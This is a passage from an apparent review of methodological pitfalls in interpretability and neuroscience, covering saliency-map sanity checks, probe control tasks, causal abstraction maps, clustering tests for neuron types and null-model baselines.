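Critics have challenged the weight test in two ways. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame its results on the choice of images. If a picture contains only a digit, both a trained and an untrained network may produce a map of the digit, and for the trained network that map is correct. They therefore built tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, the trained network's guided map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both.

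This shows that guided maps can depend on training, which fits Nie and colleagues' account of convolutional layers that block some patches. But Yona and Greenfeld present only example images, and they compare different networks. They did not test whether a single network's map changes with the class being explained, which was the more serious complaint.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A method that outputs fresh random noise every time would pass easily, because two noise maps are unrelated. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to randomisation may be noise. Randomising only the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the lake should stay irrelevant whatever the layers above do, so a faithful map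 should keep some of its structure.

The noise argument casts more doubt on a pass in the randomisation test than on a failure. The argument about intact layers could excuse a failure when some layers are left intact, but the guided maps stay the same even after every layer has been randomised. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation does better than plain gradients on a test that blurs the highest-scoring regions and measures how much the network's prediction worsens. A map could do well on the blurring test without depending on the class, since blurring the only object in a photograph will usually lower the score for its class.

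The simplest remedy is to use the gradient unmodified. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that does this was sensitive to scrambled weights. A ReLU elsewhere in the method may be harmless, because GradCAM applies one to its finished map and still passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

But using the plain gradient to measure a pixel's importance assumes that the effect of a tiny change shows how much the pixel matters. Suppose a score equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the pixel's brightness. At x = 3 the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the pixel would appear irrelevant, even though setting it to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

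### A probe that learns the category

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. It can succeed only if the activations contain the information it needs, but the last step in computing the category may happen in the probe rather than in the network.

Suppose the activations contain two numbers, a and b, and a researcher wants to know whether the model represents their being equal. A linear probe applies a cutoff to a weighted sum. It can't pick out the equal pairs, because a − b is zero for them and can be positive or negative for the rest. A probe with two ReLU neurons can compute

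ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|

which is zero only when the numbers are equal. It would score 100% even if the model had never compared them.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, from a list of 45 tags, using the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity, which is different from the selectivity of a unit.

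| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons could memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence about ELMo. In this case the linear probe did almost as well, so the conclusion holds with either probe. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably widen the gap.

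The gap also changes comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. On a version of ELMo whose context-reading layers had random weights, the probe reached 96.3%, with a gap of 20.6 points. As with the SAEs trained on random transformers, categories already present in the input can still be detected after passing through untrained layers.

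That last result is also a reason to be cautious about *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that takes a large gap to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Even if it does, training may not have put the property there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its own probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.5% on random tags. That made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control accuracy depends partly on the model, because each random tag is determined by the word and the activations contain the word. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also shows this, since the gap changed between layers even though the probe was the same.

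A control is most useful when it keeps a specific shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

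Small or linear probes largely avoid the problem, but they assume that the model stores the category in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Hewitt and Liang doubted that this always holds. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, their best tuned probe with hidden layers scored 92.8%, against 91.0% for the simpler bilinear probe. The extra 1.8 points could reflect syntax that ELMo stores nonlinearly or syntax that the probe computed. The control task can't distinguish these explanations, because the more accurate probe was also better at memorising. Its accuracy was only 3.0 points higher on the real task than on the control, against 7.9 for the bilinear probe.

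### Matching a network to an algorithm

Intervening on the network seems to avoid this problem, because it tests what the network does with its activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind one such approach, which is intended to keep interpretability research from producing "just-so" stories. A researcher proposes an algorithm, changes one of its internal variables, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output.

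Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", then compares the two answers. If the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, the output is "no". The researcher then runs the network on a second input whose left pair doesn't match, and copies whatever represents "left pair equal" from that run into the first. With the same swap, the algorithm would treat neither pair as matching and output "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

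To make the swap, the researcher has to know which part of the network corresponds to "left pair equal". An alignment map specifies this. It is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher swaps the assigned numbers, then runs the function in reverse to recover the activations. The simplest map leaves the activations as they are and assigns whole neurons to variables. A linear map can rotate the activations first, so that a variable can correspond to a direction spread across many neurons. A nonlinear map can itself be a neural network, trained to make the swaps succeed.

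Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
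- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a map can work like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can pair every possible swap with activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The conditions are fairly easy to meet. For example, the researchers found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced identical activations in a small network for the matching task.

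The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned through training. It also doesn't cover untrained networks, which don't solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally. On the matching task, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, their most complex map reached over 80% on an untrained network in the best of five runs.

They then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text stops after "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick one. With a nonlinear map, untrained models of every size reached 100%, although they can't do the task. When the researchers repeated the test on five versions of the largest model, the map failed on one, probably because they had not tuned the map's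 training.

A perfect score is no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm if an untrained model can get one too. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences used the same names. When the test sentences had new names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained model but stayed perfect on the trained one. The map for the untrained model had probably learned what to do with particular names. Testing on new names therefore gives some evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm, at least for this task and model.

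Even flexible maps don't fit every algorithm. One algorithm for the matching task just stores the first object, and no map got much above 50% on it. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm almost perfectly, but not the full 1.28 million, which suggests that the map was too small to be the lookup table in the proof.

The most convincing experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. They used two algorithms that always give the same answer to a question about three pairs of objects. One checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match, or pairs 2 and 3 both match. The other checks whether pair 2 matches and, separately, whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches. The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm. In the layer where they had placed the variables, linear maps scored essentially 100% for the correct algorithm and only about 75% and 65%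 for the wrong one. Nonlinear maps scored close to 100% for both, so the extra flexibility hid a real difference.

Linear maps had an advantage here because the researchers had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Restricting the analysis to linear maps works if a model stores its variables in separate directions, which is an assumption for an ordinary model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented.

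### When the model itself is nonlinear

Neural networks compute nonlinear functions, so they have no obvious need to store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, with "onion" representations. These networks store symbols from different positions at different magnitudes instead of in different directions, and a linear map can't separate them. But the paper says that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly.

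Some apparent counterexamples depend on what counts as linear. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. A linear map that assigns two dimensions to the day can capture it, so the rule "linear maps only" is less strict than "one direction per concept".

Linear maps may have missed real structure in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. In networks that learned the three-pair task without a prescribed algorithm, linear maps matched the first algorithm increasingly well early in training and then worse in the later layers, while nonlinear maps kept scoring almost perfectly. The networks may have started with a simple code for the variables and moved to a nonlinear one. Or they may have stopped using the algorithm. The nonlinear map's score can't rule that out, because it was often above 80% before training.

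Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a restricted tool, which can miss structure, and a flexible one, which can supply it. They compare the problem to the unresolved debate about probes. One option is to look for the simplest map that works. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, including the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The eight-layer map's score doesn't show what the model learned, but the improvement in simpler maps shows that training made the variable easier to find.

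The linear maps' scores also followed the model's own accuracy most closely, so these maps seem more reliable. Sutter and colleagues tend to agree but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task itself, so even they may have learned part of the answer.

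## How can one tell distinct groups of units from a continuum?

A clustering algorithm sorts units by how similar their responses are, and it returns groups whether or not the population contains any. The best-known algorithm, k-means, starts with a number of groups, k. It assigns each unit to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. If ten people's heights are evenly spaced from 161 to 179 cm, k-means with k = 2 splits them at 170 cm, although the gap there is no wider than any other.

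The silhouette score describes how well separated such groups are. For each unit, let a be the average distance to the other members of its group, and let b be the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The unit's score is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a clustering is the average over all units. It is close to 1 for tight groups that are far apart and close to 0 for groups that run into each other. For the ten evenly spaced heights it is 0.56. For five people spaced evenly from 158 to 162 cm and five from 178 to 182 cm, it is 0.90.

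A reader who doesn't know what a continuum scores could mistake a score of 0.56 for moderate evidence of two groups. Neuroscientists therefore run the same analysis on artificial data without groups and check whether the real neurons score higher, though it is hard to choose the right artificial data.

### Mixed selectivity

The dispute over categories is sharpest for brain areas where single neurons respond to several things at once, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an animal goes left or right depending on the pitch of a tone. Correct left choices earn a larger reward in some blocks of trials, and correct right choices do in others. The table shows firing rates for three invented neurons, in spikes per second.

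| Selectivity | Low pitch, left pays more | High pitch, left pays more | Low pitch, right pays more | High pitch, right pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Linear mixed | 10 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

In the linear neuron, high pitch always adds 10 spikes, and having more reward on the right always adds 5. In the nonlinear neuron, the effect of pitch depends on which side gives more reward.

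Nonlinear mixing is useful to downstream cells. If a population contains only the first two kinds of neuron, the four conditions are the corners of a flat shape. A downstream cell that applies a cutoff to a weighted sum then can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Adding the third neuron moves one corner out of the plane, so the downstream cell can pick out any combination of conditions. Kaufman and colleagues describe two drawbacks: a readout learned in one context may fail in another, and small changes in firing can matter more.

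Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on the experimenter's list of variables. A neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward is mixed if the list contains those two variables, but it may be pure if the list contains the value of the action instead.

Mixed selectivity doesn't settle whether neurons come in groups. Kaufman and colleagues cite recordings from rat frontal cortex in which neurons formed clear clusters, even though researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster.

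### Angles between neighbours

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, designed tests for categories of neurons and applied them to the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on more than one sense. One of these tests, PAIRS (Projection Angle Index of Response Similarity), represents each neuron as an arrow whose coordinates are the strengths of its responses to each task variable, usually after reducing the number of dimensions. It then measures the angles between each arrow and its closest neighbours and compares them with those between random arrows. If neurons come in types, their arrows bunch together and the angles are unusually small.

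Whether an angle counts as small depends heavily on the number of dimensions. The table gives the median angle to the nearest neighbour for 100 arrows pointing in random directions.

| Dimensions | Median angle to the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3° |
| 3 | 9.6° |
| 8 | 39° |

A median of 10° would be unremarkable in three dimensions but strong evidence of bunching in eight.

Raposo and colleagues found no evidence of categories of neurons in the parietal cortex. Task variables and the timing of responses seemed to be distributed at random across neurons. They concluded that the area works as a single network that other areas read in different ways as the animal's needs change.

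PAIRS compares the neurons' arrows with random arrows for which every direction is equally likely. But a population may respond more to some variables than to others without having groups. Suppose the responses to movement and sound follow independent bell curves centered on zero, and the standard deviation is five times as large for movement. About 68% of the arrows then lie within 20° of the movement axis, compared with 22% if the standard deviations were equal. These arrows are closer in direction than the random ones, so PAIRS could report structure in a population without groups.

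The elliptical version, ePAIRS, uses a null model stretched in the same way as the data. Kaufman and colleagues consider ePAIRS the more cautious test for claiming that mixing isn't random, and PAIRS the more cautious test for claiming that it is. Raposo and colleagues got their negative result with PAIRS, the test more likely to find structure.

### Categories in frontal cortex

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, reached the opposite conclusion about the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, an area involved in choices. Their neurons differed from random mixing on ePAIRS, the test that makes more allowance for a stretched continuum. They then clustered the neurons, checked that the clusters were stable, and used a regression that favours explanations with few variables. The clusters corresponded to variables such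 as reward size, the animal's confidence and the overall value of an option.

Researchers usually check stability by repeating the clustering on random subsets of the data and measuring how often the same units end up together. This is a good way to expose groups that depend on a handful of unusual units. It can also expose groups imposed on a round cloud that has none, because the algorithm can cut the cloud in almost any direction, so the groups change from one subset to the next.

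Stable groups don't imply a gap in the data, because a clustering algorithm can keep cutting an elongated continuum across the middle. For example, if k-means with k = 2 were run on two separate samples of 1,000 people from a population with heights spread evenly between 160 and 180 cm, the two boundaries would typically be only about 2 mm apart, and they would classify only about 1% of people differently.

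Evidence for distinct groups is harder to dismiss when it comes from something other than the neurons' responses. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* also reports that the orbitofrontal neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deeper brain structure, carry a lasting signal for one variable, overall value. The clustering algorithm could not have created that link between response and wiring. Still, properties can also vary together along a continuum, as Ringach pointed out about simple and complex cells.

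Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, clustered neurons once without using any variables and once according to candidate variables. They compared the groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, and found that the primate orbitofrontal cortex is categorical. Such agreement makes it less likely that the list of variables alone produced the groups. But the neurons could still form a continuum stretched along directions that happen to match the variables, since both procedures might divide it in similar places.

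Some conclusions hold whether units form distinct groups or a continuum. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that different layers of mouse orbitofrontal cortex favour different decision variables. The earlier analysis assigned each neuron exactly one variable. When they allowed a neuron to have several, the layers were still organised in the same way.

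### A matched cloud for every region

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison across brain areas in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. They used an international consortium's recordings of 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, taken while mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. Every mouse did the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain differences between regions.

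For each neuron, they fitted a regression that predicted its firing from eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, and its whisker movements. This turned every neuron into a point in eight dimensions. They then tested each region as follows:

1. Run k-means, choosing the k that gives the highest silhouette score, and accept only clusters that don't come mostly from one recording session.
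2. Draw the same number of artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian) with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The covariance captures how far the cloud stretches in each direction.
3. Cluster the artificial neurons in the same way, and repeat with many fresh draws.
4. Express the real silhouette score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average artificial score.

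In the primary visual cortex, k-means returned five clusters, which appeared as clear blocks in a plot of the sorted neurons. But some of the blocks were still visible when the researchers plotted artificial neurons from the null model in the same way, even though the null model has no groups by construction. The real clusters in this region did have a significantly higher silhouette score than the artificial ones. In a prefrontal region whose plot also seemed to show clusters, the score was not significantly higher than the null model's.

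Only three regions passed after correction for the number of tests: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Separation declined from sensory regions to cognitive ones, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a region's z-score and its place in that order. The correlation was almost the same, −0.62, when the researchers described neurons by their average firing in 16 combinations of conditions instead of by regression.

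Even in the sensory regions, the neurons in a cluster didn't respond to just one variable. One cluster in the visual cortex, for example, responded to a combination of the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice.

Posani and colleagues pooled regions that had shown no clusters individually. Clusters then appeared in two of the four larger groups of regions, with z-scores of about 5 and 7, and in the cortex as a whole. They attribute this to differences between regions. Sample size may also contribute, because quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles the z-score for the same excess in silhouette. But a larger sample can't be enough by itself, since the pooled prefrontal regions still showed no clusters.

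A high z-score is also limited as evidence for groups, because it shows only that the population isn't one bell-shaped cloud. With k = 2, a large population spread evenly along a line has a silhouette score of about 0.63, while a bell curve with the same mean and spread scores about 0.55. Given enough neurons, the test would report clusters in the even population, although it has no gaps. The dip test that Priebe and colleagues used on cells in the visual cortex would avoid this error, but it can be applied to only one score at a time.

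### What a negative result shows

A negative result is weak evidence against distinct groups if the test would probably have missed them. Kaufman and colleagues warn that tests like PAIRS quickly lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and recommend measuring that power. One way is to plant groups in artificial data and count how often the test finds them.

Suppose a test wrongly reports groups in 5% of continua. If it finds planted groups of a certain distinctness 95% of the time, a negative result multiplies the odds of a continuum over groups that distinct by 19. If it finds them only 20% of the time, a negative result multiplies those odds by about 1.2, so it provides almost no evidence.

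Posani and colleagues tested only regions with at least 50 suitable neurons, roughly 20 of the 43. Correcting for 20 tests lowers the P value threshold for each region from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes weak groups easier to miss. A region near the minimum size might also have too few neurons of a rare type to form a visible cluster.

Posani and colleagues found no significant clusters in the secondary motor cortex, but *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022) reports distinct populations there that represented the stimulus, the choice and the action. Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues analysed 20,000 neurons from one part of that region in mice making decisions based on touch, and found typical response profiles that recurred from mouse to mouse. Sample size is one possible reason for the conflict, since Posani and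 colleagues had an average of about 320 neurons per region, even before exclusions. The tasks and null models also differed, so the conflict doesn't show that either result is wrong.

Yang and colleagues' wiring results look more graded. Each source of input connected to all the populations, but with different strengths.

The final version of Posani and colleagues' study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. A press release, the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, presents the result as showing that most neurons are generalists, and Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que la mayoría de las neuronas son generalistas* (2026) led with the same claim. The cluster test doesn't establish that by itself. A population could form a continuum whether most of its neurons respond to a thorough mixture of variables or most respond almost entirely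 to one, with enough intermediate neurons to fill the gaps. To count generalists, one has to measure how many variables each neuron responds to.

Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior authors, is more careful in the press release. He says that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions, which is compatible with a continuum.

### Which cells get counted

Before any of these tests, researchers decide which cells to include, and that choice can create or hide a class. Place cells, for example, are cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Researchers have defined them by how much more active they are in that location than elsewhere, by how consistently they fire there on repeated visits, and by how much their activity reveals about the animal's position.

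A cell can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A cell that fires strongly at one corner, but only on every third visit, has a high peak and poor consistency. Another might fire slightly more along half the track on every visit, which makes it consistent but gives it a low peak. *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells identified* (Grijseels et al., 2021) applied four detection methods to the same recordings. The methods found very different numbers of place cells, with little overlap between the sets.

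Cells outside the place-cell class also carry information about location. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study of the hippocampus in which researchers excluded all the place cells and could still decode the animal's position from the remaining cells. They also report that a more flexible statistical model revealed far more mixed selectivity in a neighbouring area, the medial entorhinal cortex, than earlier studies had found. A cell can therefore seem to respond to only one variable because the analysis had no way to represent its other responses.

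Selection can begin when neurons are recorded. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Posani's co-author Liam Paninski thinks studies using a single electrode can overlook quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. Fusi says in the press release that neuroscientists spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". If those cells lay between the supposed types, removing them would have produced a gap, just as dropping people of medium height did.

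Posani and colleagues also excluded neurons for which their regression didn't improve predictions by a minimum amount, so that neurons responding to none of the variables wouldn't dominate the results. This thins out the centre of the cloud, where responses are weak, and could make a continuum look more clustered. That bias would make their mostly negative result more convincing, though it might have contributed to the positive results in three regions. They report that the results held at different values of the minimum.

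### Groups in trained networks

Researchers can train an artificial network again from a new random start, which they can't do with a brain. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes 20 networks trained separately to choose between options. All of them developed units for the value of an offer, the value of the chosen option, and the choice itself. Researchers have described the same types of neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex of primates.

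The types recur across training runs, so luck in any one run can't explain them. But the task could produce the same continuum every time, and an analyst who looked for the same variables would then find the same "types" in it. The variables are also closely related. The chosen value, for example, rises with the value of the better offer, so a unit that follows one will usually follow the other to some extent. Clustering the units and comparing them with a matched cloud would show whether few units fall between the types.

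The same comparison would help with the language-model neurons that Han and colleagues selected for four domains. Each neuron has an estimated effect on each domain, so it can be treated as a point in four dimensions. A cluster test could show whether the neurons form four groups or a single cloud with a few long arms. The test would have to include neurons below the top 0.1%, because the cutoff could remove neurons that lie between the groups.

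### Random concepts with the right geometry

Null models matter just as much when researchers study categories of concepts instead of units. Some researchers have reported that related concepts have a distinctive geometry in language models, with the vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" at the corners of a simplex (a shape like a triangle or tetrahedron, in any number of dimensions). They also reported that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal".

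*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that random concepts show the same geometry. High dimension and whitening together produce it. Whitening rescales word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction.

The simplex is almost unavoidable because any four points form the corners of a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which practically never happens in a space with 2,048 dimensions.

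The right angle is less obvious. Take n words at random and suppose that their whitened vectors all have squared length L and are at right angles to one another, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions. Let p be the average of all n vectors, as a stand-in for "animal", and let c be the average of any m of them, as a stand-in for "bird". In a product of two averages, only the product of each word with itself contributes, so

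p · p = n · L/n² = L/n

c · p = m · L/(m · n) = L/n

and therefore p · (c − p) = 0. The step from p to c is at right angles to p whichever words were on the list.

Even randomly chosen words can look like a separate group. If word vectors have 2,048 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, 50 randomly chosen words have an average dot product of about 41 with their own average vector. For all other words, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 6.4, so a histogram would show two groups with a wide gap between them.

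The gap comes from circular analysis, because each of the 50 words helped determine the vector it is then compared with. If the researcher computes the average from some of the words and tests the rest, the left-out members of a random list score about 0, like any other word. Left-out animal words should still score higher than other words if the model represents animals as similar, but a higher average score wouldn't show a gap between animals and everything else.

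## Which checks separate an artifact from real structure?

Leavitt and Morcos advise testing whether an interpretability result reflects the method or the system under study. This takes several checks because each detects a different kind of artifact.

| Check | Artifact it catches |
|---|---|
| Measure before the threshold | A gap that the threshold creates |
| Sweep the cutoff and report the whole curve | A class that exists at only one cutoff |
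| Select on one half of the data, measure on the other | Units that scored well by luck |
| Run the method on a null model | Structure that the method would report anyway |
| Run it on data with planted structure and on data with none | A method that misses real structure or sees it everywhere |
| Repeat with other seeds and methods | A result that belongs to one run or one tool |
| Intervene | A unit that responds to something but has no effect |

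An invented example shows how to apply these checks. Suppose an analyst searches 10,000 ReLU neurons in a language model, using 40 passages about astronomy and 40 about other subjects, and neuron 812 stands out with a selectivity index of 0.92. In a collection of 100,000 passages, 2% of which are about astronomy, 19 of the 20 that activate the neuron most are about astronomy. The analyst calls it an "astronomy neuron" and counts it as one of 180 "topic neurons" in the model.

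### Looking again at the recordings

The analyst should start by plotting the pre-activations. For neuron 812 they follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for astronomy and −1.5 for everything else. Adding 2 to the neuron's bias would leave the curves just as far apart but lower the index from 0.92 to 0.56, so much of the high index comes from the threshold's position. The neuron responds more strongly to astronomy, but 31% of astronomy passages don't activate it and 7% of other passages do. Because astronomy is rare, 83% of the passages that activate the neuron are about something else.

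A gated neuron has two pre-activations, g and u, and the analyst needs to plot both. An SAE latent's pre-activation is computed by the SAE, not the model, so it is better to plot how far the model's own activations extend along the latent's direction. Plotting pre-activations can also lead an analyst to dismiss a division that is real in the network's output, just as the division between simple and complex cells is real in their spikes.

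The next step is to vary the cutoff. The analyst counted a neuron as a topic neuron if its average response to some topic was at least 2 standard deviations higher than to everything else. If the count is 410 at a cutoff of 1.5, 180 at 2 and 80 at 2.5, there is no plateau where the count barely changes, and the "topic neurons" are just the upper tail of a continuum. A plateau would be stronger evidence of a class, but only if the score didn't create it. The selectivity index can't exceed 1, so neurons with very different responses pile up near 1, which can leave few neurons just below them. The analyst should also repeat the test with a score based on pre-activations. Reporting the counts at every cutoff also keeps the analyst from publishing only the most impressive one.

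Chance could also produce a large difference. If all 10,000 neurons were noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest difference between the two sets of 40 passages would still be about 0.86. Neuron 812 had a difference of 2.3 on the original passages and 2.0 on new ones, so chance seems an unlikely explanation.

But that calculation assumes that the 80 passages are unrelated. Passages from one article share a vocabulary and style, so a neuron that doesn't respond to astronomy itself may still respond similarly to all of them. Suppose each set of 40 passages came from only four articles, and half the variation in each neuron's response came from differences between articles. The largest chance difference would then be about 2.0, and about 280 neurons would seem to respond more strongly to astronomy by more than 1.

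Testing on a held-out half wouldn't expose this if both halves came from the same articles. The neuron with the largest chance difference would still show a difference of about 1.8. The analyst has to keep each article entirely in one half, and should preferably also test on a different collection of text, since BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection.

### Choosing a null model

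A good null model removes the claimed structure and keeps everything else that could produce the same result. What it keeps determines which explanations the comparison can rule out.

| Null model | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The recorded activations | The link between inputs and labels |
| Random directions | The activations as a whole | The choice of particular neurons or latents |
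| Surrogate data | Chosen averages and correlations | Any finer structure, such as gaps |
| Random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Whatever the network learned |

Shuffling labels is the easiest check, but the shuffle has to respect how the data are grouped. If the astronomy passages came from four articles and the others from four more, shuffling the labels of individual passages would put the largest difference expected by chance at under 0.9, when the true figure is about 2.0. The analyst should instead shuffle the labels of whole articles. There are only 70 ways to assign the astronomy label to four of the eight articles, so the P value for a single neuron can't be lower than 1/70, or about 0.014. The limit is this high because the 80 passages provide only eight independent observations.

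Comparison with random directions tests the narrower claim that individual neurons or latents are special. Random directions keep all the information in the layer, so a concept may still be in the network even if it is just as easy to find along them. The directions should have the same overall spread as the model's activations, because uniformly drawn directions are easier to beat, as the frozen SAE baselines showed.

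Surrogate data are artificial recordings that share chosen statistics with the real ones. Neuroscientists have used them to test reports that activity in the motor cortex "rotates", meaning that it traces loops over time when plotted in two suitable dimensions. Smooth activity produces loops easily. If one neuron's firing rises and falls as a sine wave and another's does the same a quarter of a cycle later, plotting one against the other gives a circle, even if the neurons are unconnected.

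*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies a control for this problem that Elsayed and Cunningham published in 2017. The method generates artificial recordings that match the real ones in their averages and in their correlations across time, neurons and conditions, but are otherwise as random as possible. Rotation counts as a discovery only if it is stronger in the real recordings than in the artificial ones. The matched clouds that Posani and colleagues used to test for clusters follow the same principle.

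Ordinary shuffling often can't separate an artifact from real structure. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* examines whether neurons represent a choice in the same way throughout a trial. A representation could look stable simply because the neurons' activity is correlated, which limits the directions in which the population can change, and varies smoothly over time, which limits how fast it can change. Shuffling the time points keeps the correlations but destroys the smoothness, while shuffling the task conditions does the opposite. The researchers therefore needed surrogate data that kept both.

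Real structure may also fail to beat a null model because there are too few recorded signals. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotation in the neurons was significant against surrogate data, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the much smaller number of muscle and movement signals. Because the surrogate test could have missed rotation in so few signals, they compared the muscles and movements with equally small samples of neurons.

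### What a random network can rule out

Méloux and colleagues recommend testing interpretability results against networks with random weights. To show why, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive (P < 0.05). A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

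Such results have been called "dead salmon artifacts", after a dead salmon that was shown photographs in a brain scanner. The correlations may well be the same kind of error. BERT has 12 layers, so testing ten components in each would give about six correlations at this level by chance. The comparison fits the probe less well, because a dead salmon's brain carries no information about the photographs, whereas random layers still give "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, which the probe could have picked up.

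Their test repeats the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

P = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

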